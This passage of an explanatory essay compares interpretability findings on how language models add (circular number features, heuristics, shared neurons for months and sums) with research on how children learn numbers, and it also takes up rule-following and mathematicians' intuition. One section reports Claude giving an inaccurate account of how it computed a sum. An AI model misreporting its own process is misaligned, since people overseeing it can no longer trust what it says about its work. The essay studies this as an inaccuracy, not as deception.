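The researchers also examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in its training. The heuristics accounted for most of its arithmetic from the earliest copy that could do arithmetic reasonably well, and they built up gradually from there. There was no sign of grokking, in which a general procedure would have replaced the heuristics later in training.

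This is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that language models collect shortcuts, because each of the small network's five circles is also unreliable on its own. The circle with frequency 14 can barely separate 17 from 25, just as a rule for last digits can't separate 158 from 168. The small network's method is a principle because its circles together pick out exactly one answer for every possible sum. A language model's partial rules could also form a principle, depending on how well they fit together and how wide a range of sums they cover.

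On that test, the models in this study don't do very well. Llama3-8B made errors on sums of numbers below 1,000, which a patient child with pencil and paper would get right. But Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise, so they could have missed an organisation that nobody thought to look for. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas school arithmetic works on separate digits. The researchers acknowledge that models which read one digit at a time might add differently.

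### Near 92 and ending in 5

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines partial answers in a similar way when it adds 36 and 59. As Queloz and Beckmann describe the result, one pathway uses stored associations between sums and their answers to estimate that the total is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

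A child who adds 6 and 9 and gets 15 has to carry the 1 to the next column, or the answer will come out as 85. Claude doesn't carry the 1 here, at least not as a separate step. It uses its estimate of the sum to choose between 85 and 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be less than 5 off. An estimate of 92 is 3 off, so it leads to 95. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, the same answer a child gets by forgetting to carry.

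Each pathway supplies something the other lacks, and the combination is reliable as long as the estimate is good enough, so it would be odd to call this guessing. Queloz and Beckmann's warning against dismissing shortcuts applies here. But for longer numbers, the model would need either a far more precise estimate or many more pathways to fill in the digits between the first and the last. People also seem to have separate ways of handling approximate and exact numbers, as a later section explains.

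### One calculator for sums and months

If a model has learned a principle of addition, and not just responses to sums, one might expect it to use the same machinery for addition problems that don't look like sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, such as "what month is six months after August?"

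There was good reason to expect a separate mechanism for each. Earlier work had found that language models represent months in one circle, with December next to January, and weekdays in another. The small network shows how useful a circle can be. A model that turned eight places from June on a circle of twelve months would land on February without further calculation.

Asked for the month eight months after June, Llama-3.1-8B treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The addition happens in layer 18 and depends largely on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

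These neurons also use circles, but ones suited to decimal numbers rather than the calendar, repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. On the circle that repeats every 5, an answer of 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. The circle for 2 shows that the answer is even, which rules out 9 and 19, and the circle for 20 separates 14 from 4. Within each circle, several neurons push the result in different directions, and their combined push points to the sum's position on that circle.

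The best evidence that the model computes 14 as an intermediate step comes from moving activity between prompts. Feucht and colleagues took the relevant part of the model's activity from "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they instead put activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because questions about months never require it to keep track of hundreds. The model gave the expected number in over 60% of these cases, counting answers with an extra hundred, and never answered with a month.

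At this stage, the model also represents the total rather than the month. Both 9 and 21 correspond to September, but prompts that added up to 9 produced different numbers from prompts that added up to 21 when the researchers moved them into an ordinary sum.

Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons of that type in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Most of that smaller loss came from sums in which both numbers were large, so Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons that help with larger numbers.

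### What sharing adds to the case for a principle

Llama-3.1-8B treats "eight months after June" and "6 + 8" as the same problem. It could instead have memorized which month names go with which intervals and stored sums separately. Next-token prediction allows that, and there are few enough months to make it practical. Connecting facts that look different is a large part of what people mean by grasping a principle. The connection is also hard to explain by which words occur together, since "14" appears in neither the question about June nor its answer.

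Anthropic found similar sharing across languages. When researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model translated the result into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This is consistent with larger models reusing more of what they have learned, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

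The addition mechanism also suggests that at least some of the model's neurons for addition are parts of an organised procedure rather than a loose bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues described an unordered collection of rules in Llama3-8B, a close relative of the model that Feucht and colleagues studied. Feucht and colleagues found clusters of neurons, one for each circle, and the neurons in each cluster work together. The two studies used different methods and ranges of numbers, so they may both be right about what they measured.

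Feucht and colleagues did not, however, work out how the model gets from 14 to February, a step it often gets wrong. For intervals of up to a year, the model was right 82% of the time on months, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. It may also name the wrong month when asked what comes twenty months after October. But when the researchers moved the model's activity from failed prompts like this one into an ordinary sum, the correct total (30 in this example) came out 63% of the time. The model was therefore less reliable at finding the remainder than at adding.

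Llama-3.1-8B couldn't do arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24 when explicitly asked to. It can turn 14 into February but can't reliably say what 14 is modulo 12, which is the same step without the calendar. A person who understood why the answer was February would see that the two questions are alike. So the model has a shared method for addition, but not for the whole of clock arithmetic.

The study also covers only one fairly small model and only questions that count forwards, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons would help with "four months before July". The 28 shared neurons show that the model applies one procedure in several places, but not that it could explain the procedure, justify it or tell when it doesn't apply.

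### Asking the model how it added

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens. That description was wrong, because their trace of the calculation shows that Claude used a rough estimate of the sum and the last digit instead.

Claude's incorrect description need not be an attempt to deceive. A model learns to explain sums from the written explanations of people who learned to carry. It learns to produce the answer in one step through training to predict the next token, and no text tells it how to do that. The two abilities can therefore develop separately. Claude was wrong about how it had produced an answer it had already given. If it had written out its working before answering, it might really have added by carrying.

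People make similar mistakes. In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998) gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can solve these by adding and then subtracting, or by noticing that the fives cancel out. Calculating takes much longer, so the time indicates which method the child used. Siegler and Stern timed each answer and asked the child how they had found it. Most of the children used the shortcut before they could report it. They began to answer far too quickly to have calculated, while still saying that they had added and subtracted.

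Adults can be just as wrong about their own thinking. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone who was asked directly about it denied that it had played any part.

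Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own judgments often don't observe how they reached them, and instead give a reason that would be plausible for someone in their situation. In several experiments, outsiders who only read a description of the situation guessed the same reasons that the participants had given. Claude seems to do something similar when it says that it carried the one to add 36 and 59, since anybody would guess that someone adding those numbers had carried.

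The resemblance has limits. Many of the children reported wrongly only at first and could describe the shortcut after a few more problems. Nobody has shown that Claude's report improves with practice. People can also often report their method correctly when they do a sum slowly, step by step, and Nisbett and Wilson's examples don't imply otherwise.

### "If you can't explain it, you don't understand it"

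Queloz and Beckmann discuss the common rule of thumb that someone who can't explain a thing doesn't really understand it. They think the rule works well enough for people, whose abilities to explain, apply and predict usually go together, but misleads when applied to language models.

The evidence from children and shoppers suggests that the rule needs more care even for people, because "explain it" can mean two things. A teacher who asks a pupil to explain a sum may want to know why the method works or what the pupil did. Siegler and Stern's children failed to say what they had done, but it would be strange to conclude that they had no grasp of cancelling when they had just discovered it.

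Claude also failed to describe its own method. When asked how it added 36 and 59, it described a valid way to add them, but not the one it had used. This false report is evidence against trusting what models say about their inner workings, but it is not, by itself, evidence that Claude doesn't understand addition.

But the same facts also weaken the case for understanding. If the explanation and the sum come from different mechanisms, a correct explanation is weak evidence that the model will add correctly, just as GPT-4o's correct explanation of a rhyme scheme was weak evidence that its poem would rhyme. Somebody therefore has to check the model's sums, whereas a pupil's clear explanation of carrying is good evidence that the pupil will get the next sum right.

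A more useful test is whether the model can use its explanation. A pupil who writes 36 + 59 = 85 has probably forgotten to carry. A model that knows what carrying is for should be able to identify this mistake and predict that the same pupil will write 75 for 47 + 38. If it could do this for many kinds of mistake, including ones that textbooks don't discuss, it would be using the school method to reason about arithmetic, even though it adds by another method.

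## How children move from reciting numbers to understanding them

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander suggests that children learn sums partly by predicting the teacher's next word. The idea fits counting better than sums. Shortly after they turn two, many children can recite the numbers up to about ten, much as older children recite the alphabet. They know which word comes next, but if someone asks them for three blocks, they grab a handful.

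### Handing over three

The psychologist Karen Wynn studied this gap in the early 1990s with a task called Give-a-Number, in which she asked children for different numbers of toys from a bowl. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues, 2006) describes her findings. At first, a child hands over one toy when asked for one, and several when asked for any larger number, regardless of which number it is. Four or five months later, on average, the child also gets "two" right, and after a similar wait, "three".

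The pattern changes at "four". Every child Wynn found who knew that word also knew the other number words in their count. These children had started counting out the toys. They reached this stage at about three and a half on average, and the youngest was not yet three.

The younger children could point at toys and say the number words. But when Wynn then asked how many toys there were, they repeated the last word of their count only about 20% of the time, compared with about 70% for children at the final stage. Some changed their count to match the number requested, so a child who had handed over three toys instead of five might count them as "one, two, five".

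For about a year, children are roughly where sceptics think language models are. They know the order of some number words but not what most of them mean. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because learning a meaningless string first clearly doesn't prevent children from understanding numbers later, but the string alone doesn't produce that understanding, since they can already recite it throughout that year.

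Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel argue instead that children have the principles of counting from birth and fail Wynn's task because it's too hard for them to remember the number requested while counting out a set. Gelman found that even some two-and-a-half-year-olds could count and give the right total when she just showed them a card and asked "What's on this card?", but she didn't test the same children on Wynn's task. Le Corre and colleagues gave easy and hard tasks to the same two- to four-year-olds. With a few exceptions, the children who failed the hard tasks also failed the easy ones, so the difficulty of Wynn's task probably isn't the main reason children fail it.

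### From three to any number

The Harvard psychologist Susan Carey has the best-known account of how children get past this stage. Carey (2004) calls the process bootstrapping. Children memorise a list of number words before learning what they mean, and the order of the list later helps them work out the meanings.

Children learn the meanings of the first few number words using abilities they already have as infants. If researchers hide one, two or three objects in a box, infants search until they have found them all. With four or more, they stop too early. Infants therefore seem able to keep track of about three objects at once. A child could learn "two" by linking the word to a remembered pair, such as two fingers, and checking whether a new group matches it one for one.

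This method stops working at three or four, which is also where the children in Wynn's studies stopped learning words one at a time. Carey proposed that the child then notices a parallel. Moving from "one" to "two" in the list goes with adding one object, and so does moving from "two" to "three". The child concludes that the same holds for the rest of the list. In mathematical terms, the child has discovered the successor function,

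S(n) = n + 1,

which gives each number the next one.

If this is right, children who can count out any number of toys should know that one more than five is six. In *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) tested 84 children who met Wynn's criteria for the final stage. Many did not know which of two numbers they could count to was larger, or that neighbouring numbers differ by one. They did better with numbers around 5 than around 25, even if they could count past 30.

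In the usual test, an experimenter says there are five fish in a bowl, adds one where the child can see it, and asks whether there are now six or seven. *Starting small* (Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which children who could count out sets were right only 67% of the time when the bowl started with four or five fish, compared with 50% for guessing. Schneider and colleagues found that children who couldn't yet count out sets could solve such problems for the few numbers they knew. The researchers think both groups of children initially link particular words to particular groups of objects, so a child who knows that five and one more is six can't use that to work out what comes after adding one to twenty-five.

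However, a child may fail this test simply because they can only count from one, and saying what comes after twenty-five requires starting in the middle of the list. Wege, Gilmore and Inglis, in *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function* (2025), avoided this problem by having three- and four-year-olds build up sets while seeing only one object at a time. Most could build sets of exactly the sizes they could give when all the objects were visible. This suggests that children grasp "one more" for small numbers early on, then gradually extend it to larger ones.

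Carey has since changed her account. Carey and Barner, in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, accept that counting out toys correctly may at first be one more procedure that children carry out blindly. They give approximate ages, mostly for American children:

| Age | What children can typically do |
|---|---|
| Just over 2 | Recite number words to about ten |
| 2½ to 3½ | Give one object on request, then two, then three |
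| 3½ to 4 | Count out any number in their list |
| About 5½ | Understand that every number has a next one |

Children learn what number words mean at very different ages. Rousselle and Vossius, in *Acquiring the Cardinal Knowledge of Number Words*, tested 213 Belgian children and followed another 34 over time. They found that learning took much longer than Wynn had reported, and that children also learned the larger number words one by one.

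Piantadosi (2012) argued that simple association between words and groups of objects can't explain how children learn to count, because association would produce gradual learning, but children's understanding changes suddenly. If the Belgian results are right, that argument is much weaker, which matters for the comparison with language models.

The last step in the table is a better argument against pure association. Nobody has seen a labelled group of 4,000,017 things, yet a six-year-old may be sure that there is a number after 4,000,016. The rules for making number words probably help. *Understanding Infinity* describes two neural networks that learn to give the next number. One has a separate symbol for every number, like a child who has memorised a list, and the other has separate places for tens and units. Learning that 26 follows 25 doesn't help the first network find what follows 35,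 but the second can apply the same change to the units. A learner can get this regularity from the words alone, so text could plausibly teach this part of understanding numbers.

### Sums as learned associations

In 1984, Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed that children learn sums by association too. They watched four- and five-year-olds do small additions. The children sometimes answered at once and sometimes counted on their fingers or aloud.

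In Siegler and Shrager's model, each sum has links of different strengths to several possible answers. The chance that answer a comes to mind is

P(a) = s_a / (sum of all the strengths),

where s_a is the strength of the link to that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child's link from "2 + 2" to 4 has 80% of the total strength, while the link from "3 + 4" to 7 has only 30% and the link to 5 has 20%. If the child gives an answer only when its share is above 50%, "four" comes out immediately and 3 + 4 has to go to the fingers. Whatever answer the child then reaches, right or wrong, gets a stronger link for next time.

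This looks a lot like a language model's probabilities for the next token. Some of the children's mistakes also look like next-word prediction. When asked for 3 + 4, they often said 5, the word that comes after "three, four" when counting.

But the children's associations came partly from their own counting. A child who works out 3 + 4 on their fingers produces a new example to learn from, without hearing anyone say the answer. Pure next-token prediction has no such step, because the training text supplies every answer. Training a model on its own checked solutions is closer to what these children do.

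### Keeping the denominator

Pupils can make mistakes with fractions when they learn from a lopsided set of examples. To add fractions with equal denominators, they keep the denominator, so 3/5 + 4/5 = 7/5. To multiply fractions, they have to multiply the denominators too, so 3/5 × 4/5 = 12/25. A common mistake is to keep the denominator when multiplying and write 3/5 × 4/5 = 12/5. The answer must be less than 4/5, because three fifths of something is less than the whole of it, but 12/5 is three times as big as 4/5.

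Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler (2017), in *A computational model of fraction arithmetic*, attribute the mistake of keeping a shared denominator when multiplying to the exercises pupils get. Textbooks have many additions and subtractions with equal denominators but rarely ask pupils to multiply two such fractions. If 95 of every 100 exercises with equal denominators were additions or subtractions, a pupil who always kept the denominator would get the denominator right in those 95 and have little reason to notice that the operation matters.

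The researchers built a simulated pupil and gave it the problems from a widely used textbook series. The simulation chooses a procedure based on how strongly it has learned to link each one with features of the problem, such as the operation and whether the denominators are equal. When a procedure gives the right answer, the simulation becomes more likely to use it next time. It has no representation of what a fraction is, so it can't detect that 12/5 is too big.

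An early version, which Braithwaite and Siegler describe in *A Cognitive Model of Fraction Arithmetic*, made most of the errors seen in children in one of two ways. The simulated pupil either used a procedure where it didn't apply or, when stuck, improvised a way to continue. *Towards a Theory of Rational Arithmetic* reports that the full model reproduced eight patterns that earlier studies had found in children. It also describes a study in which pupils in sixth and eighth grade, mostly aged 11 to 14, got only 52% of fraction problems right. Braithwaite, Leib and colleagues (2019) also used the model to predict individual differences, which took the form of four distinct patterns of performance. A successor, described in *A Unified Model of Arithmetic*, learns from six years of textbooks and also handles whole numbers and decimals.

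A good fit shows that a learner could make these mistakes without understanding fractions, but not that children learn this way. *Children learn spurious associations in their math textbooks* (Braithwaite and Siegler, 2018) looked for the associations directly, by showing pupils two fractions and asking which operation was likely to go with them. This is a prediction task with no mathematically correct answer, since one can add or multiply any two fractions. Pupils in the United States and China tended to choose addition or subtraction when the denominators were equal, in line with their textbooks. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists one attempt, from 2026, as successful.

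This is probably the best evidence that people learn mathematics partly by associating things that often occur together. It is also evidence that learning this way can interfere with understanding. GPT-4 made a similar kind of mistake when it did worse on a formula with unfamiliar numbers than on the equally simple formula for converting temperatures.

*Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues, 2024) describes more such habits with word problems and equations. Some children add up all the numbers whenever they see "in total". Others are comfortable with 2 + 4 = □ but struggle with □ = 2 + 4, as if the equals sign meant "now write the answer". Boguraev and colleagues asked GPT-4o to turn equations into word problems, then to recover the equations from those problems. It returned the original equation 52% of the time and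 its mirror image only 0.2% of the time, so it also treated the two sides differently. This isn't necessarily a failure, because expert mathematicians also read meaning into which side comes first, even though they understand that the two sides are equal.

### Benny

In 1973, Stanley Erlwanger described a twelve-year-old called Benny, who was making better-than-average progress in his mathematics course. Benny worked alone through booklets and took tests, which an assistant marked against an answer key. If he scored 80% or more, he moved on.

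Erlwanger talked to Benny and found that he had invented many of his rules. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and the bottom and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2. Both 4/11 and 11/4 became 1.5, which didn't bother him. He also thought that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. He had noticed that an answer could be marked wrong because its form differed from the one in the answer key. He concluded that right answers were largely a matter of convention, and he saw mathematics as a large collection of rules that somebody had made up.

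Benny often had his answers checked against the key, but nobody asked how he got them. Training a model on automatically checked answers has the same weakness, since it reinforces any method that produces an accepted answer. Harder problems reveal some bad methods, as they would have revealed Benny's, but only if someone includes them.

Benny lacked what the mathematics educator Richard Skemp called *relational understanding*, which is knowing what to do and why. In a 1976 article, Skemp distinguished it from *instrumental understanding*, which is knowing a rule and being able to use it. In one of his examples, a pupil has learned that the area of a rectangle is length times breadth. Asked for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, the pupil answers 300 square centimetres and explains that areas are always in square centimetres.

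Skemp compared following memorised rules and understanding why they work to two ways of finding one's way around a town. Someone who has memorised routes does well until they take a wrong turn, while someone with a map in their head can recover from almost anywhere. The transformers that learned Manhattan only from shortest paths were like the person with memorised routes, since they completed almost no rides with forced detours. The comparison suggests testing both pupils and models in mathematics by giving them a problem on which the usual rule fails and seeing whether they notice.

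### The pupil who writes 1000, 1004

However, a test can include only some of the cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a famous example. A teacher trains a pupil to continue series such as "+2" and checks him on numbers up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to go further, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil says he is going on in the same way. He might have understood the instruction all along as "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", which is consistent with all his earlier answers.

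Saul Kripke turned the example into a sceptical argument in 1982. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which he defines by

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

In that case, the correct answer is 5. Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

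You could reply that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. But you have only counted heaps up to some size, so the sceptic can ask the same question about "count". You could reply instead that you were disposed to say 125. Kripke answers that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that a disposition describes how someone will answer, not how they should. Also, no one is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime.

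The same problem applies to language models, because their training text is finite too. If a learner has only seen sums with totals below 113, those examples fit both ordinary addition and the clock arithmetic in the previous section. Critics of Carey's account raised a similar problem about counting, because the first few number words also fit a list that eventually loops back to the start. Margolis and Laurence reply to these critics in *How to learn the natural numbers* (2008).

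Looking inside a learner only partly settles which rule it follows. The small network that added by turning circles has no special case for numbers above 57, so researchers can rule out quus as a description of its method. But every physical device has limits and faults, and someone has to decide which outputs count as faults. When Llama-3.1-8B names the wrong month, one can say it is adding months badly or perfectly following a strange rule that isn't addition. Someone examining the neurons in a human brain would face the same choice.

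Kripke's answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact inside the individual. People say that a child means plus when the child's answers agree with theirs often enough and the child accepts correction. The pupil who writes 1004 fails that test if he doesn't accept correction. This fits how teachers judge pupils, and it allows a child to come to mean plus gradually. One could judge a model by the same standard. Many philosophers find the answer unsatisfying because it describes when people will say that someone means plus without explaining what meaning plus consists in. But it does explain why a finite set of examples can be enough to teach a rule, even though the examples never logically determine it.

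### What children have besides words

Children and language models both learn patterns from examples, and both make mistakes that come from the particular examples they got. The clearest difference is how much language they need. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run the BabyLM competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears between 2 million and 7 million words a year. Even at the higher figure, a four-year-old who has just learned to count out toys has heard about 28 million words. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has been given roughly 11 trillion words, about 400,000 times as many. By thirteen, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, and the model's total is still over 100,000 times larger.

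The comparison leaves out what children see and touch. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, and blind children learn to count too, so vision can't be the whole explanation. Still, the gap makes it unlikely that a child is simply the same kind of next-word predictor trained on less text.

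Children have objects to count, and Carey and Barner think that repeated counting helps them work out how words, objects and groups relate. But handling objects doesn't automatically teach children these relations. In one study they describe, children shared fifteen sweets equally between three recipients. The experimenters let the children count one share, then asked how many sweets the other recipients had. Four-year-olds failed to infer the answer, while most five-year-olds succeeded.

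Language also helps children learn number words. Some dialects of Slovenian have special word endings for exactly two things. Children who speak them learn "one" and "two" sooner than children whose dialect lacks these endings, although both groups get similar practice at counting. So children can learn something about number from the form of sentences, as one would expect if text carries part of the meaning.

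Children also have people who correct them. A good teacher who notices that a pupil has kept the denominator can ask why, draw a picture or choose an example where the rule obviously fails. Post-training that marks only a model's final answers is more like Benny's answer key, which showed only whether his answers matched.

Finally, children start with some sense of number. Besides keeping track of up to three objects, infants can roughly tell larger groups apart, and so can many animals. Their accuracy depends on the ratio between the group sizes, so 10 and 20 are easier to tell apart than 10 and 11. Some psychologists think the meanings of number words come from this approximate sense, and point out that children with a sharper version of it tend to be slightly better at arithmetic.

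Carey and Barner disagree, because a rough sense of size contains no idea of a next number. They cite an experiment in which 60 children who could already count out sets learned which of two particular pictures showed ten animals. When the children saw new animals in a new arrangement, they chose correctly between 10 and 20 only 52% of the time, although children of that age can easily see that the two groups differ in size. They hadn't connected the word "ten" to their rough sense of how many that is.

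By the age of five to seven, children have linked each number word up to about six to a sense of its size, and adults have done so up to about ten or twelve. For larger numbers, people match the number list as a whole to their sense of size, so a single misleading hint about the largest group they will see can shift nearly all their estimates. Adults therefore have a rough way and an exact way of handling numbers, and they learn to connect the two through experience. Claude also used a partly rough and partly exact method to add 36 and 59, but it had to learn both parts in training.

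## What mathematicians' intuition is, and how far prediction resembles it

Mathematicians often feel sure of a result before they can prove it. If that feeling comes from patterns they learned from years of examples, a language model might acquire something similar. Much of the evidence about mathematicians' intuition comes from their own descriptions, and people often misdescribe their own thinking. But psychologists have also tested chess experts, and neuroscientists have scanned mathematicians' brains.

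### Insight after long work

Around 1880, the mathematician Henri Poincaré was studying a new family of functions, which repeat under certain transformations roughly as a sine repeats every 360°. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that no such functions existed before he found some. He then left on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto a bus, it occurred to him that the transformations were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails. He recalls in *L'Invention Mathématique* that he felt "a perfect certainty". He went on with a conversation and checked the result when he got home.

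Poincaré took such moments as a sign of long unconscious work. He also admitted that the certainty he felt was sometimes mistaken, and that he found this out only when he tried to write the proof.

Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition fits part of this story, because Poincaré noticed that something he had constructed matched something he already knew. But he was the first to notice the match, so it can't have been an answer stored in his memory.

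The mathematician Jacques Hadamard took up the subject after hearing of Poincaré's lecture on it, and asked other mathematicians how they thought. *Mathematical Illustration* (Harriss and Stange, 2026) summarises his finding that many of them did not think directly in words or symbols. Hadamard also described what he pictured when he went through Euclid's proof that there is always a larger prime. The proof multiplies the primes up to, say, 11, which gives 2,310, and adds 1. Dividing 2,311 by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must all be larger than 11. Hadamard pictured the primes as a confused mass, the product as a point far away and the new number as another point just beyond it. He used this picture to keep all the parts of the argument in view at once, though it doesn't contain the argument itself.

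The mathematician Terence Tao gives a less dramatic account. In his early advice to students, *On requests for career advice*, he says that most problems are solved by patient work, that "Eureka" moments are rare and that he doesn't have them. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor warn in *As Thurston Says* against generalizing from what famous mathematicians say, because mathematicians' opinions about their work vary and change.

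### Seven ways to think of a derivative

The essay in Hanna and Larvor's title is by William Thurston, a geometer known for his visual imagination. Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), lists several ways of thinking about the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. Applied to the function x² at x = 3, where the derivative is 6, they look like this:

| Way of thinking | What it gives for x² at x = 3 |
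|---|---|
| Infinitesimal | A tiny change in x produces a change in x² six times as big |
| Symbolic | The rule turns x² into 2x, and 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Logical | The ratio of the changes stays within any chosen distance of 6 if the change in x is small enough |
| Geometric | The tangent to the curve has a slope of 6 |
| Rate | Something that has travelled t² metres after t seconds is moving at 6 metres per second when t = 3 |
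| Approximation | Near 3, x² is close to 9 + 6(x − 3), which gives 9.06 at 3.01, where the true value is 9.0601 |
| Microscopic | Under a strong enough microscope, the curve looks like a straight line with a slope of 6 |

Thurston remembers working to absorb each of these and reconcile it with the others. He says the differences start to disappear when people translate them into precise definitions. He then skips to number 37, which involves a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle", to show that one person's clear image can intimidate somebody else.

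The different ways of thinking about a derivative are useful because they fail on different problems. The graph of |x|, the function that removes minus signs, is a V with its corner at zero. A student who knows only the rule for powers of x can't tell whether the function has a derivative there, but one who imagines looking at the graph under a microscope can see that the corner remains at any magnification, so there is no derivative.

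Thurston attributes these ways of thinking to separate mental abilities, including language, spatial sense, logic, a sense of process and association. He groups intuition with association, describes it as sensing something without knowing where it comes from, and says that words and detailed pictures can interfere with it. Little of this thinking is written down. One specialist can often explain a proof to another in minutes with gestures and sketches, but the same proof takes an hour to present in a talk and hours or days to read in a paper.

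A language model learns most of its mathematics from that written record. *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?*, from the American Mathematical Society, reprints Thurston's answer to a student beside Tao (2007). In that answer, Thurston says that turning concepts into symbols is much easier than recovering them from the symbols. Harriss and Stange go further and argue that drawings and models carry knowledge that text does not.

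This is a reason to expect models to have difficulty learning the concepts, but it doesn't prove that they can't. Thurston reads papers by looking for the idea between the lines, and some texts, including his list, describe the concepts directly. Testing a model on cases such as |x|, where one way of thinking has to correct another, would show more than asking it to recite all seven ways of thinking on the list.

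### Intuition after rigour

*Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, discusses Tao's division of a mathematician's education into three stages. In the pre-rigorous stage, students learn from examples and loose explanations, such as a derivative being a slope. In the rigorous stage, usually at university, they learn to work from exact definitions and proofs. In the post-rigorous stage, they return to intuition, now tested against proofs. Tao says that the point of rigour is to destroy bad intuition "while clarifying and elevating good intuition". Ideally, every rough argument would suggest its exact version, and vice versa.

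For example, anyone who imagines a curve as a line drawn with a pencil will expect it to have a tangent nearly everywhere. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians constructed continuous curves that have no tangent at any point. A student who has studied one no longer trusts the picture of a pencil line, but can still imagine magnifying the curve and ask whether it ever starts to look straight.

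Experts' intuitions need correcting too. Early computer pictures of the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape, showed specks that seemed separate from the main body. Harriss and Stange recount that the publisher of one picture removed the specks, so Benoit Mandelbrot drew them back by hand on the copies he gave out. Adrien Douady and John Hubbard then proved that the whole set is connected, so the specks are joined to the main body.

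The first stage of a language model's training is nothing like Tao's sequence, because it mixes school exercises with research papers. Post-training on checked solutions is closer to the rigorous stage, since it weakens habits that lead to wrong answers. But Tao's students also learn to check solutions themselves, and can tell why a hunch failed. Experienced mathematicians even judge a proof before checking it, by what Klowden and Tao (2026) call its "smell" in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*.

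### "You just get used to them"

People who think mathematical understanding is largely familiarity like to quote John von Neumann: "In mathematics you don't understand things. You just get used to them." The quotation is poorly attested. It comes from a footnote in Gary Zukav's popular physics book *The Dancing Wu Li Masters* (1979), published 22 years after von Neumann died. Zukav got the story from the physicist Felix Smith, who got it from a friend who had asked von Neumann for help at Los Alamos. In the story, von Neumann told the friend to use the method of characteristics, a technique for solving certain differential equations, and made the remark when the friend said he didn't understand it.

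The reference site Today in Science History calls the wording fourth-hand and very likely not verbatim, and has found no source for it other than Zukav. The University of St Andrews' *Quotations* page also cites Zukav.

Even if von Neumann said it, he may have been joking, or telling a man with a problem to solve that he could start using the method at once. Thurston also had to get used to derivatives, but for him this meant reconciling several ideas of what a derivative is. Using a rule repeatedly can produce that kind of understanding, or it can just make someone faster at applying the rule.

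### What a chess master sees

Chess offers better evidence about intuition than anecdotes do, because researchers can measure what experts recognise. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from the middle of real games, each with about 25 pieces, to a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking at a position for five seconds, the master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, all three players remembered only a few, and the master did no better than the beginner.

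So the master didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one item. He also put pieces back in bursts with pauses between them, which suggests he was recalling one group at a time. Fernand Gobet and Simon later pooled results from many players and found that stronger players do have a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

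The master remembered chess positions better when they were likely to occur in real games, just as GPT-4 decoded messages more accurately when the messages were likely. This similarity supports the view that both learned from the statistics of their experience, but it is weak evidence against the ability of either to reason.

### Whether training meets the conditions for skill

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trustworthy intuition are an environment with reliable cues and enough practice with feedback to learn them. Training on next-token prediction provides an enormous amount of practice, with feedback on every token. The cues are more reliable in some texts than in others. For example, the earlier lines of a calculation largely determine its last step, whereas a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from their name.

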